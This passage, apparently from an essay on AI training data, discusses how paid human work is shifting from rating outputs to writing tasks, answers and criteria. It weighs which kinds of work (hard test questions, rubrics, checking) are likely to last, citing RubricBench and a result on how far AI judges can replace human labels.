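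But nobody would have paid people to give 2.4 million verdicts for one training run, so most of that work is new rather than taken from human raters. Companies have shifted towards paying people to write tasks, answers and criteria, and the spending reports suggest that the total is large and growing. Spending doesn't show how much of this work companies need, though. A developer may pay for expert data because its competitors do, or because it is too risky to find out what would happen without it.

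The evidence for 2026 suggests that human work is shifting to other tasks more than it is disappearing. How long it lasts depends on the kind of work. Stumpers are no longer worth buying once a model can handle them, and each replacement needs more time or a rarer expert. Work on ordinary rubrics also looks vulnerable, given how close GPT-4o came to the physicians. People may be needed for longer to supply the criteria that models miss in *RubricBench*, since these depend on noticing what a user would want when the request itself is flawed. The case for continued human work is strongest for checking, because Dorner's proof shows that a judge can replace at most half of the human labels in a test as long as it is no more reliable than the model it marks.
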